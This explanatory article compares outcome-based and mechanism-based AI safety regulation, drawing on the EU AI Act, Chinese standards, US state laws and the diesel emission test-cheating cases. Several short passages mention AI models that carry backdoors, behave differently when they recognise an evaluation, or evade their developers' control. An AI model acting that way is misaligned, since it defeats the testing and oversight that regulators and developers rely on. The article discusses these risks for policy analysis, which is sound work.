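# Specifying AI safety requirements by outcomes or by mechanisms

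## What does it mean to require an outcome or a mechanism?

An AI safety requirement is a rule meant to keep an AI system from doing harm. Lawmakers can write such a rule in two ways. An outcome-based requirement states a result to achieve or avoid and leaves the method to the developer. A mechanism-based requirement states how the developer must build, train or run the system, or what the developer must show about its internal workings. Regulators of factories, cars and aircraft have faced the same choice for decades. The choice is harder for AI because a modern system's behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions written line by line. A trained model is a very large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted step by step until the model's outputs fit its training data and later feedback. Developers therefore know how they trained a model far better than they know what it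 will do in a new situation, or why.

Chinese regulators have required both a mechanism and an outcome to address one hazard, a chatbot or image generator that produces illegal or harmful content. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in effect since 1 November 2025, requires providers to filter all their training data before using it, with keyword lists, classification models, manual spot checks or other methods. In addition to this mechanism, the standard requires an outcome: at least 90 percent of the outputs sampled from a model must contain none of 31 listed risks, which include incitement to subvert state power, age discrimination and breach of privacy.

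A provider can comply with one of these rules and break the other. It could filter every document and still produce a model that defames people, since a model can assemble a false accusation out of harmless material. Or it could skip the filtering, train the model afterwards to refuse bad requests, and reach the 90 percent pass mark. An inspector could verify the filtering largely from the provider's records, but checking the 90 percent mark requires running the model. An appendix to the standard describes a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing generated content. The mark is fairly lenient, since a service could pass even if 200 of 2,000 sampled answers contained a listed risk.

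### Four types of rule

The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of a 2018 study of safety rules for hazardous industries, draws the same contrast, which it calls means and ends. It also distinguishes rules that target a single contributor to a problem (the micro level) from rules that target the whole problem (the macro level), and the two distinctions together give four types of rule. American car safety law is mostly micro, with hundreds of federal standards that deal separately with lighting, braking, stability and occupant protection, each of which affects road deaths and injuries. Fuel economy law is macro because it sets an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet without regulating weight or engine size.

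| National Academies' term | Plain name | Industrial example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | Design requirement | Install a particular type of valve | Filter all data before training on it |
| Micro-ends | Performance requirement | Keep sulfur dioxide emissions below a set level | Keep 90 percent of sampled outputs free of listed risks |
| Macro-means | Management requirement | Establish and carry out a safety management programme | Adopt a safety strategy for model updates and reassess the model after important ones |
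| Macro-ends | General outcome duty | Keep the workplace free from recognized hazards | Compensate people whom an AI system harms |

The plain names fit the grid well but not perfectly. For example, the fleet average for fuel economy addresses a whole problem, but it works as a performance requirement because it has a measurable pass mark.

Design requirements are the easiest to check and the furthest from the harm. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Cary Coglianese, who sat on the National Academies committee, argues that design requirements for AI would force regulators to tell firms exactly how to design, train and use their algorithms, which regulators will almost surely never have the capacity to do. That seems too strong as a claim about every design rule, since the Chinese filtering duty is one and has already been written, but it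 is hard to dispute for a regime made up entirely of such rules.

Performance requirements address harm more directly and let firms look for better methods, provided that someone can measure the result. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, complain that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. In aviation, by contrast, a safety-critical function such as flight control may have at most a one-in-a-billion (10⁻⁹) probability of failure per hour of operation. China's 90 percent mark is a partial exception to their complaint. It is numerical, but it is based on a count of bad outputs and doesn't measure the probability or size of any harm.

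Where results are hard to measure, regulators can use management requirements instead, but they then need staff who can review a firm's own plans and check whether it carries them out. General outcome duties need no such review in advance. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act, for example, requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious harm, and the prospect of a penalty is supposed to make them comply. That prospect may not deter them enough. As the National Academies point out, a firm may underrate its liability because it expects no accident, or because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. If a single failure could be catastrophic, relying only on penalties after the event may be unacceptable.

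An outcome-based duty can still be enforced when the failure involves AI. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) classes data protection law as outcome-based, meaning that in theory the reason for a failure is irrelevant. It describes how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the problem was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because whoever deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible.

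### Labels that mislead

Management requirements are often called "performance-based", which is nearly the reverse of what they are, because they prescribe activities. The firm must analyse its risks, write a plan, train its staff, check its own compliance and revise the plan, and it may not substitute another activity that it thinks would work better. When the National Academies committee matched common labels to its four types, it put "performance-based regulation" beside both output limits and management systems. The confusion is understandable because people use the phrase as the opposite of "prescriptive", which tends to sound like a criticism, and a management rule leaves a firm free to choose its own valves, software and safeguards.

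The firm does not have to reach any particular level of safety. In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese and Thomas Menzies, the committee's staff director, call the performance label a mistake for this reason. They add that a required result would be particularly hard to demonstrate for catastrophic failures, which are complex and rare. Under the committee's scheme, rules that call for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, are also management rules. So when a legislator describes an AI bill as performance-based, it is worth checking whether the bill states a required result. If it doesn't, a developer that wrote an adequate plan and followed it has complied, even if its model later causes a disaster.

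Choosing between principles and rules is different from choosing between outcomes and mechanisms, though people often confuse the two. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places requirements for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) on a spectrum from general to specific. Near one end is a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Near the other is a rule that developers must fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers. The principle happens to name an outcome and the rule happens to name a method, which makes it easy to assume that a specific requirement is always one that names a method.

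Whether a requirement sets an outcome or a mechanism is separate from how specific it is. China's 90 percent pass mark is a specific outcome. The European Union's AI Act requires a mechanism, but a vague one: users of high-risk systems must give human oversight to people with appropriate competence and adequate training. Schuett and colleagues report that writers have used "performance-based", "outcome-based", "goal-based" and "management-based" as other names for regulation by principle, and they say that all these approaches are less specific than rules, which is wrong for a numerical pass mark. They advise lawmakers to begin mostly with principles under close oversight and become more specific as knowledge improves. This advice could apply to both outcomes and mechanisms.

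### Two senses of "mechanism"

In AI regulation, "mechanism" can mean either a method that the law requires the developer to use or a computation inside the model. These differ because prescribing a training procedure gives engineers no knowledge of how the resulting model will work, whereas they do know how a prescribed valve will work.

A rule may concern what people do or what a model contains, and the Standardization Administration of China has issued both kinds. Its rules on what people do require providers to filter their data and to separate the training environment from the one in which the model serves users. Its rule on what the model contains requires providers to inspect the model regularly for backdoors (hidden behaviours that particular inputs trigger) and to deal with any they find, for example by further training, although the clause does not name a method of inspection.

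A duty to remove backdoors is a mechanism requirement because the condition it sets is internal to the model. A model with a backdoor may give normal answers for years if nobody enters the input that triggers it. The duty can sound like an outcome-based rule because it names a condition to reach and leaves the method open.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computation. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, describes it as the study of circuits, features and representations, roughly the working parts of the computation and the information they carry, in contrast to explanation from inputs and outputs alone. A developer could follow every prescribed training step, keep perfect records and still have no interpretability results. A law could also require evidence about a model's internal computation without restricting how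 the developer trains it. Someone who says that AI law should "regulate the mechanism" might want either prescribed training steps or evidence about internal computation, and the two differ greatly in technical difficulty.

### Three things called outcomes

"Outcome" is also ambiguous. It can refer to a model's output in a test, its behaviour in use, or harm in the world. For example, a chatbot that answers medical questions might give safe answers to a fixed list of test questions about drug doses, but get a dose wrong when a patient asks in his own words at the end of a long conversation. The patient may be harmed if he takes that dose, but not if a pharmacist catches the error first. A test score is some evidence about behaviour in use, and behaviour in use is some evidence about harm, but each inference needs its own support.

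A behavioural evaluation judges a model by its outputs and actions, without examining its internal computation. It measures only what the model does in the test, not the later effects of using it. This is true even of an elaborate simulated workplace, because the testers still choose the situations. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which small changes to a prompt's form that preserved its meaning switched leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent. They treat this as definitive proof that certification by benchmark (a standardised test) can pass unsafe systems. The experiments show at least that a score can depend on how the test prompts are phrased, and users may phrase the same requests differently.

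More testing narrows that gap if the problem is too few test questions. It helps less if a model behaves differently under test, as some diesel cars did in emissions tests. *Position* argues that a model that suppresses a property during evaluation can produce the same behavioural evidence as a model that never had the property.

How directly behaviour causes harm also depends on the system. A chatbot's bad advice usually does harm only if someone acts on it. An agent is a model that pursues a goal set by its user. It chooses its own steps, calls on software tools or other models, and acts directly on outside systems, for example by making a payment. If it pays the wrong account, it causes harm immediately. Agents are also harder to test. Reed and colleagues use the term "runtime behavioural drift" for changes in an agent's behaviour as its interactions accumulate. Because of this drift,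 an agent may act differently in its third month of service than it did in testing.

Performance requirements for AI mostly apply to test output, because that is what anyone can measure before release. General outcome duties apply to harm, and separate monitoring duties tend to cover behaviour in use. China's standard, for example, requires providers to watch for malicious inputs and promptly correct safety problems they find while the service is running.

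### Trigger, duty and evidence

Few laws are entirely outcome-based or entirely mechanism-based, and even a single rule may mix the two. A rule has a trigger, which determines who must follow it; a duty, which is what it requires; and evidence, which is what the authorities accept as proof of compliance. Schuett and colleagues similarly divide a regulatory regime into target, requirements and enforcement. Enforcement is broader than evidence because it includes fines, licences and the removal of systems from the market.

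The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models use different types of requirement for the trigger, the duty and the evidence. The trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Act treats a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. This threshold depends on how the developer made the model and involves no test of what the model can do. The duty is largely to manage risk. The developer must assess and mitigate systemic risks, develop safeguards against misuse, monitor the model and report serious incidents. Much of the evidence is behavioural, because the developer has to evaluate the model, and the rest is documentation of how the developer trained and tested it.

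Once the parts are separated, a reader can object to one and accept another. Schuett and colleagues describe compute as only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. That would be a serious objection to using compute as evidence of safety, but it is a much weaker objection to using it as a trigger, where the figure serves as a first filter and a risk assessment follows. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the safety testing of language models, takes the compatible view that thresholds in compute, model size or benchmark scores need evidence on behaviour and governance alongside them, and that policymakers should not treat them as complete assurance.

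The evidence a requirement calls for can also change how strict the duty is in practice. On paper, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to achieve its outcomes and to demonstrate that they have. Reed and colleagues argue that this apparently absolute duty softens once a regulator publishes guidance, because a firm that followed the guidance but still failed can often expect only to have to correct the failure for the future. Regulators also find it hard to justify heavy penalties for an isolated failure at a firm with sound governance. Reed and colleagues call the resulting standard "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but some way short of an absolute obligation. The AI Act writes a similar shift into law for high-risk systems. Once official EU standards exist, the law presumes that a system conforms to the Act if its developer shows that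 it complied with them.

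## What have other industries learned about the choice?

Governments have long preferred performance requirements to design requirements, because a firm that chooses its own method can pick the cheapest one that works and switch when a better one appears. A carmaker facing a limit on exhaust emissions can adjust the fuel mixture, make the car lighter or fit a pollution-control device, and it knows its engines better than regulators do. According to the National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, President Clinton ordered US agencies to set performance objectives instead of methods wherever feasible, and later White House guidance said that performance standards "are generally preferred to design standards".

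Performance standards sometimes leave less freedom than they appear to. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut its nitrogen oxide limit for diesel engines by nearly 90 percent in 2007, most manufacturers had to fit catalytic converters because nothing else then available would meet the limit. For a while, the limit effectively required a particular device. The evidence that performance standards work better is also thin. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese calls their superiority "largely theoretical, even conjectural". His evidence comes mostly from cases that went wrong, so it shows how performance standards fail but not how often.

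### Engines that passed the test

In October 1998, seven companies with 95 percent of the US market for heavy-duty diesel engines agreed to spend more than $1 billion, including an $83.4 million civil penalty, to settle charges that they had evaded emission limits. The Justice Department's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) alleges that about 1.3 million engines met the limit on nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, during the EPA's 20-minute laboratory test but emitted up to three times the limit on the highway.

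The method depended on when the engine's computer injected fuel into the cylinder. Later injection produces less nitrogen oxide but uses more fuel. The EPA's test simulated city driving, with frequent changes of speed and load. The engines injected late under those conditions, then switched to earlier injection after a stretch of steady running, which suggested highway driving. The tractor maker John Deere tested two engines in the early 1990s and found that the switch improved fuel economy by 16 percent.

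The companies denied breaking the law. According to *Regulating by Litigation* (Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak, 2004), they argued that the numerical limit applied only under the conditions of the official test, which their engines passed. EPA officials said they discovered the problem in 1997, when they retested an engine. But a congressional staff report found that in 1991 Mercedes-Benz had shown the agency data on a competitor's engine whose timing changed once it had run for longer than the test. Caterpillar, one of the seven companies, helped to fund Morriss and colleagues. *Taking Enforcement on its Own Terms* replies to them that the case was ordinary enforcement. Whoever was right, the regulator measured emissions only in the test, so the companies could claim that passing it was their whole duty, although it was supposed to be evidence that they had met that duty.

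The settlement added a European test with 13 steady-running conditions, an emissions cap of about 1.25 times the standard across a wide range of operation, and checks on engines in use. Carol Browner, then head of the EPA, said in *Announcement of Settlement with Heavy Duty Diesel Manufacturers* (Browner, 1998) that a new test simulating actual driving would ensure that "this type of violation never happens again".

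It happened again in cars. According to the Justice Department, a Volkswagen engineer who pleaded guilty admitted that his team began designing a diesel engine for the US market in about 2006, realised that the engine could not meet the stricter American standards, and wrote software to recognise the emissions test instead. The test runs a car through a fixed sequence of speeds on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill. *US regulator missed its best chance to catch VW cheating* (Keyser, 2015) reports that the software checked the steering wheel position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software turned up the emission controls during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

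The EPA's own laboratory ran spot checks on Volkswagen's 2009 models, but it repeated the same treadmill tests and so confirmed the company's results. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between test and road emissions in 2014 by driving the cars on real roads with portable measuring equipment. The EPA had helped develop that equipment more than a decade earlier but had used it mainly on trucks, which polluted more and whose manufacturers had a record of cheating. Volkswagen was still improving the software that detected tests in 2014. According to DieselNet, the company's engineers suspected that driving in test mode was damaging exhaust parts, so they made the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software detected a test.

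More treadmill tests would only have produced more passes, and the same could be true of testing an AI model that recognises an evaluation. Volkswagen's conduct was illegal because of a rule about mechanism. US law banned "defeat devices", meaning designs that weaken emission controls outside the test. The version for heavy-duty engines, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2024) reproduces, lets the EPA test an engine under any conditions reasonably expected in normal use. If the agency investigates a design, the manufacturer has to show that it does not weaken the controls. The ban on such designs therefore supported the emissions limit, but it had little effect until someone measured a car's emissions on the road.

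### Ratings that drifted away from the road

Carmakers can game a test without secret software. In 2009 the European Union adopted a limit on carbon emissions from new cars, and around the same time several countries began taxing higher-emitting cars more heavily. These policies relied on laboratory ratings of fuel consumption. In *Self Regulation, Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law*, Reynaert and Sallee (2016) compared the ratings with records of 27 million fuel station visits by drivers in the Netherlands. Cars used about 5 percent more fuel on the road than their ratings indicated before the policies, and over 40 percent more by 2014.

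Reynaert and Sallee estimate that gaming accounts for about 75 percent of the apparent improvement in fuel economy. They could not observe the tests, so they infer this from the size and timing of the gap between rated and on-road fuel economy. They also count some fairly mild practices as gaming, such as fitting test cars with special tyres that roll more easily or installing stop-start systems that save more fuel in the laboratory than in traffic. Still, the gap widened at every major carmaker. It had stayed small in the early 2000s, when fuel was expensive and an inflated rating would have helped to sell cars.

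Their explanation is that regulation changed buyers' interests. Without a limit, someone who buys a car with an exaggerated rating pays too much and may avoid that brand next time, which keeps manufacturers fairly honest. Under a strict limit, buyers can benefit from gaming because real compliance would make cars more expensive. In their simulations, a 5 percent exaggeration cost buyers about €150 per car when there was no limit. When the same exaggeration let the manufacturer avoid a required 5 percent cut in emissions, buyers gained about €500 per car, while everyone else bore the harm from the extra carbon. Customers therefore had little reason to expose the false ratings. A fuel tax would not have given buyers and manufacturers this shared interest, because drivers would have paid for every litre they actually burned. Users who want an AI system with fewer restrictions might likewise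 have little reason to complain about an inflated safety score.

### Harm from a single measured goal

A performance requirement can also cause harm even when every firm complies honestly. US regulators at first required containers for medicines and hazardous household products to be hard for children to open, but set no standard for adults. Manufacturers complied with containers that many adults also struggled to open. Some adults therefore left their aspirin bottles open, which made it easier for children to poison themselves. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults be able to open the containers.

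Coglianese's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, in The Regulatory Review, describes a similar problem with early air bags. The required crash test used dummies the size of an average adult man, so manufacturers built air bags that inflated at a speed suited to a man's body. The bags protected many people, but they killed children and smaller adults in front seats during otherwise minor accidents. Regulators now require dummies of several sizes. In each case, the original test measured one important thing but missed another, and regulators discovered the gap through injuries. Similarly, a requirement that only limits harmful answers could reward a chatbot for refusing ordinary medical questions.

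Making a goal broader and vaguer can make it unenforceable. New Zealand adopted flexible performance standards for buildings, but according to the National Academies, they were too vague for officials to enforce. Coglianese says this approach contributed to a crisis involving up to 90,000 leaky and mouldy buildings.

### Methods that went out of date

Prescribing methods has also worked. US and Canadian regulators require pipeline operators to install cathodic protection, usually a low-voltage current that prevents steel pipe from corroding. Engineers understand this kind of corrosion well and the remedy works under a wide range of conditions, so letting each operator find its own would achieve little.

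In offshore drilling, by contrast, installations became more complex as companies moved into deeper water, and the risks changed so much that regulators sometimes struggled to identify them, let alone prescribe a remedy. The US offshore regulator kept many of its detailed rules but began to loosen some. In 2016, for instance, it required companies to keep the steel casing near the centre of a well so that cement could surround it properly, but it did not require the usual bow-shaped device for doing so because engineers were developing alternatives. Revising a prescription can be slow. Even when a US regulation only refers to an industry standard, the agency must ordinarily amend the regulation before a newer edition of the standard applies. A law that named a particular AI training technique could also become outdated before it was revised, especially since AI techniques change much faster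 than drilling equipment.

Performance requirements have this problem too, because the test is itself a prescribed method. Morriss and colleagues quote a trade magazine as saying of the truck case that the EPA had asked for new technology but "wrote enforcement procedures based on old technology". The emission limit allowed manufacturers to use electronic engine controls, but the test was still designed for engines that could not distinguish one kind of driving from another.

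### Accidents too rare to count

Regulators can often judge a rule aimed at common accidents by changing it and checking whether accidents fall, but they mostly can't do this for rare ones. Suppose an offshore industry has a 2 percent chance of a major disaster each year, and a new rule halves it. The chance of ten years without a disaster rises from about 82 percent to about 90 percent, so a disaster-free decade is likely whether or not the rule works.

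Counting smaller accidents may not help regulators prevent disasters. The National Academies note that a drop in drilling injuries or helicopter accidents may have little discernible effect on the risk of an explosion or a capsized platform, because these disasters happen when several faults interact. A regulator can end up focusing on a lesser problem because it is easier to measure.

Near misses are more informative, and the US offshore regulator has a confidential system for reporting them. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* concludes that these reports can help regulators monitor the effects of their rules and help firms judge their own safety programmes. But near misses may not track major accidents closely enough to justify an enforceable limit on them, and a limit would give firms a reason to report fewer.

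The National Academies see a use for management requirements when dangers arise from the way a particular site operates, because the firm knows its own equipment and procedures better than the regulator does. They do not claim that accident records prove that these requirements prevent disasters. The benefit is whatever a firm does beyond what it would have done anyway, which is hard to isolate when, say, a drilling contractor already follows similar rules in other countries. The argument for management requirements is based on the weakness of the alternatives and does not establish how much safety they add.

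### Absolute duties that soften

A duty to achieve an outcome might seem to avoid these difficulties, because the regulator need only check whether the firm achieved it. Data protection authorities have taken this approach with AI. In 2023 the Italian authority temporarily banned ChatGPT for including personal data in its outputs without a legal basis. Authorities in four countries held the facial-recognition company Clearview AI responsible for software that had automatically collected more than three billion images of faces. Reed and colleagues explain that UK financial regulation goes further by making certain senior staff, as well as the firm, personally responsible for the required outcomes.

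In practice, regulators enforce such duties as if they required only due diligence, partly because even a good governance system can reduce a risk but not remove it. Reed and colleagues base this finding mainly on regulators' published policies, which are better evidence of what firms can expect than of what regulators have done. The policies also allow regulators to be severe. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, promises to take account of self-reporting and strong accountability arrangements, but it reserves the right to use its most significant powers immediately in serious or high-risk cases. Firms may therefore benefit less from this leniency after a disaster than after an isolated breach.

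A due diligence standard still changes what a firm proves by complying. The firm shows that it took care, which is roughly what it would have to show under a management requirement. Reed and colleagues identify a further problem, that careful monitoring creates detailed evidence of what a firm knew. Some firms may prefer to monitor very little so that they can plead ignorance.

### Where each type has worked

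The National Academies committee complains that claims about the different types of rule are too often anecdotal and that systematic research is lacking. Still, the cases suggest that design requirements suit a well-understood hazard with a remedy, such as cathodic protection, that nearly every firm can use and an inspector can see. Enforcing them also takes few staff. Using checklists, about 125 US offshore inspectors make more than 20,000 inspections a year. Small firms may also prefer design requirements. When US regulators extended management requirements to gas distribution, many small utilities said that they lacked the engineers to design their own programmes and would rather have specific instructions.

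Performance requirements need a measurement closely connected to the harm and hard to separate from normal operation. The EPA's limit on mercury from power plants fits well, because the link between mercury and illness is well understood and instruments can monitor the gases from a plant's chimney. Dave Cooke, an analyst at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, writes in *Diesel Emission Controls Work…Which Is Why They Are Under Attack* (Cooke, 2026) that the improved diesel rules adopted after the truck scandal significantly reduced soot and nitrogen oxides. But in *Truck Loopholes 101* (Cooke, 2022), he blames continuing pollution on weak checks of how trucks perform on the road.

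Management requirements are more practical when firms differ widely and their risks come from complicated operations, if the regulator has the staff to check compliance. The UK and Norwegian offshore regulators employ relatively large expert staffs for fewer than 500 installations, and British inspectors spend days on board talking to workers and watching them. With weaker oversight, firms can treat the required plan as paperwork. Some small chemical firms even moved hazardous stock off-site to stay below the quantity at which the requirements applied, and kept some of it in unsafe conditions.

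General outcome duties work best as a backstop to other rules. They need no routine inspections, and a catastrophe is hard to hide. But the law caps liability for nuclear accidents and oil spills, where the damage could be greatest, which weakens the deterrent.

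## How do current laws decide which AI systems to cover and what to demand?

Rules for pipelines and diesel engines rarely leave much doubt about what they cover, because pipelines and engines are easy to recognise. Lawmakers writing AI rules must first decide which systems to cover, which is harder because the same model can write birthday messages in one office and rank job applicants in another. They have variously selected systems by intended use, by capability, and by the size of the model or of the company that made it. The duties vary less than these criteria. Under each law, a developer mostly has to assess risks, write plans and disclose them.

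### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, places its main duties on "providers", which develop an AI system and put it on the market, and lighter ones on "deployers", which use it in their work. It bans some practices, imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, and has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. One product can fall under several of these categories. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "Digital Omnibus on AI".

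The banned practices include scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet. The Omnibus added bans on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026.

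Many capable image generators could probably produce such material if a user tried hard enough, so lawmakers needed a narrower test than whether a system can produce it. A provider breaks the new bans if it releases a system intended for this purpose. It also breaks them if the system's design, training or capabilities make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

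The test for systems with other purposes combines an outcome with a mechanism. A system that could foreseeably produce the prohibited material fails the test only if it lacks adequate safeguards. The Omnibus mentions data cleaning, refusal training, content filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards but prescribes none of them. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, though the Omnibus sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". One prohibited image therefore doesn't prove a breach. The provider's defence would be much like the due diligence that data protection authorities accept in practice.

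A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. A system is also high-risk if it is a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. For the listed uses, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk despite a listed use, but it must then document that assessment and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment.

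A product component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The Omnibus narrowed the purpose test by tying it to the purpose that the provider sets, so software meant only for convenience or efficiency does not meet it. Software that schedules a lift to save electricity has no safety purpose, but it would still qualify if a fault could make the lift move with its doors open. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a law firm's briefing, advises providers to consider guardrails against such realistic failure modes. Coverage therefore depends partly on an outcome, although a hypothetical one that somebody has to predict.

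Providers of high-risk systems must run a risk-management system, use training data that meets quality criteria, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. These are design and management requirements. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This is closer to a performance requirement, but the Act sets no pass mark. To show compliance, the provider must compile the technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out this check itself.

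The Omnibus also changed a duty aimed at a result into one mostly about effort. Providers and deployers used to have to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee any specific level of it, so a company could probably comply with a course that teaches its staff very little. The stated reason for the change was the burden on firms, particularly small ones.

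The Act's requirements for general-purpose models depend on capability. Every provider must document its model, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The heavier duties described earlier, such as evaluating the model and mitigating systemic risks, apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one.

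| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new prohibitions, and the marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
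| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance by older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The European Union delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and assessment procedures. Lawmakers had agreed years earlier which systems to cover and what to require of them, but firms still had no settled way to prove that they complied.

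### California, New York and Illinois

The three American state laws state the harm they aim to prevent much more precisely than the EU does. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models above a compute threshold and places most of its duties on those that also exceed a revenue threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

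- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition specifies an outcome and limits what can cause it. It also sets a high threshold. A model that helped thousands of unconnected swindlers steal modest sums would not pose a catastrophic risk under this definition, however large the total, because no single incident would reach $1 billion.

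SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, secures its models and responds to incidents. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, notify the state of serious incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is not itself a violation, so a developer whose model contributed to 60 deaths could still have complied with all of these duties. The statute requires the developer to define its own thresholds and does not set an acceptable level of risk.

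Because the law requires developers to keep their own promises, it gives them a reason to promise little. A firm that commits to delay release if a model passes a named test takes on an obligation that a rival with vaguer language avoids. Publication partly offsets this incentive, because customers, journalists and legislators can compare the documents.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger than the final law and would have barred some releases as too risky. Even so, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) placed it among bills that had moved from liability towards transparency. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes the signed act as a replica of California's law, including in addressing models that evade control.

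Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that all the state bills define catastrophic risk by a threshold of between 50 and 100 casualties or damage above $1 billion. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes with little human control, and most also cover loss of control over the AI. The bills impose largely the same duties: a safety framework, a risk assessment, mitigation measures and publication. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes harm to fundamental rights.

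The states differ most in the evidence they require from developers. In July 2025, legislators amended SB 53 to require outside evaluators, but they removed the requirement before the final text. Early versions of RAISE had the same requirement, which met fierce opposition. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, requires an annual independent audit of a developer's safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). An auditor could catch a firm that ignores its own framework, and neither of the other laws guarantees such a check. But a firm with a weak framework may pass the audit by following it faithfully.

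The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, defends this approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws. The paper argues that lawmakers should begin with mandated transparency because detailed rules cannot keep pace with AI, and that transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. This is a good argument against detailed design requirements, but it is less persuasive against a general outcome duty, such as liability for the catastrophe that the statutes already define, because such a duty prescribes no technique that could go out of date.

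Politics partly explains the gap between the harm and the duties. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have placed obligations on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong industry opposition. CSIS observes that the most demanding approaches have failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law. State laws agree on disclosure partly because companies would accept it, so their agreement is weak evidence that disclosure is the best approach.

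### Federal proposals

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and others introduced the most developed proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July as a separate bill drawn from a broader draft. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee session in September and for new language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

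Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a bill that would require risk-management frameworks, published descriptions of models, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. The bill would replace differing state rules with uniform national standards. Its requirements resemble those of the Illinois law, but coverage depends instead on how much a company spends on AI research and development.

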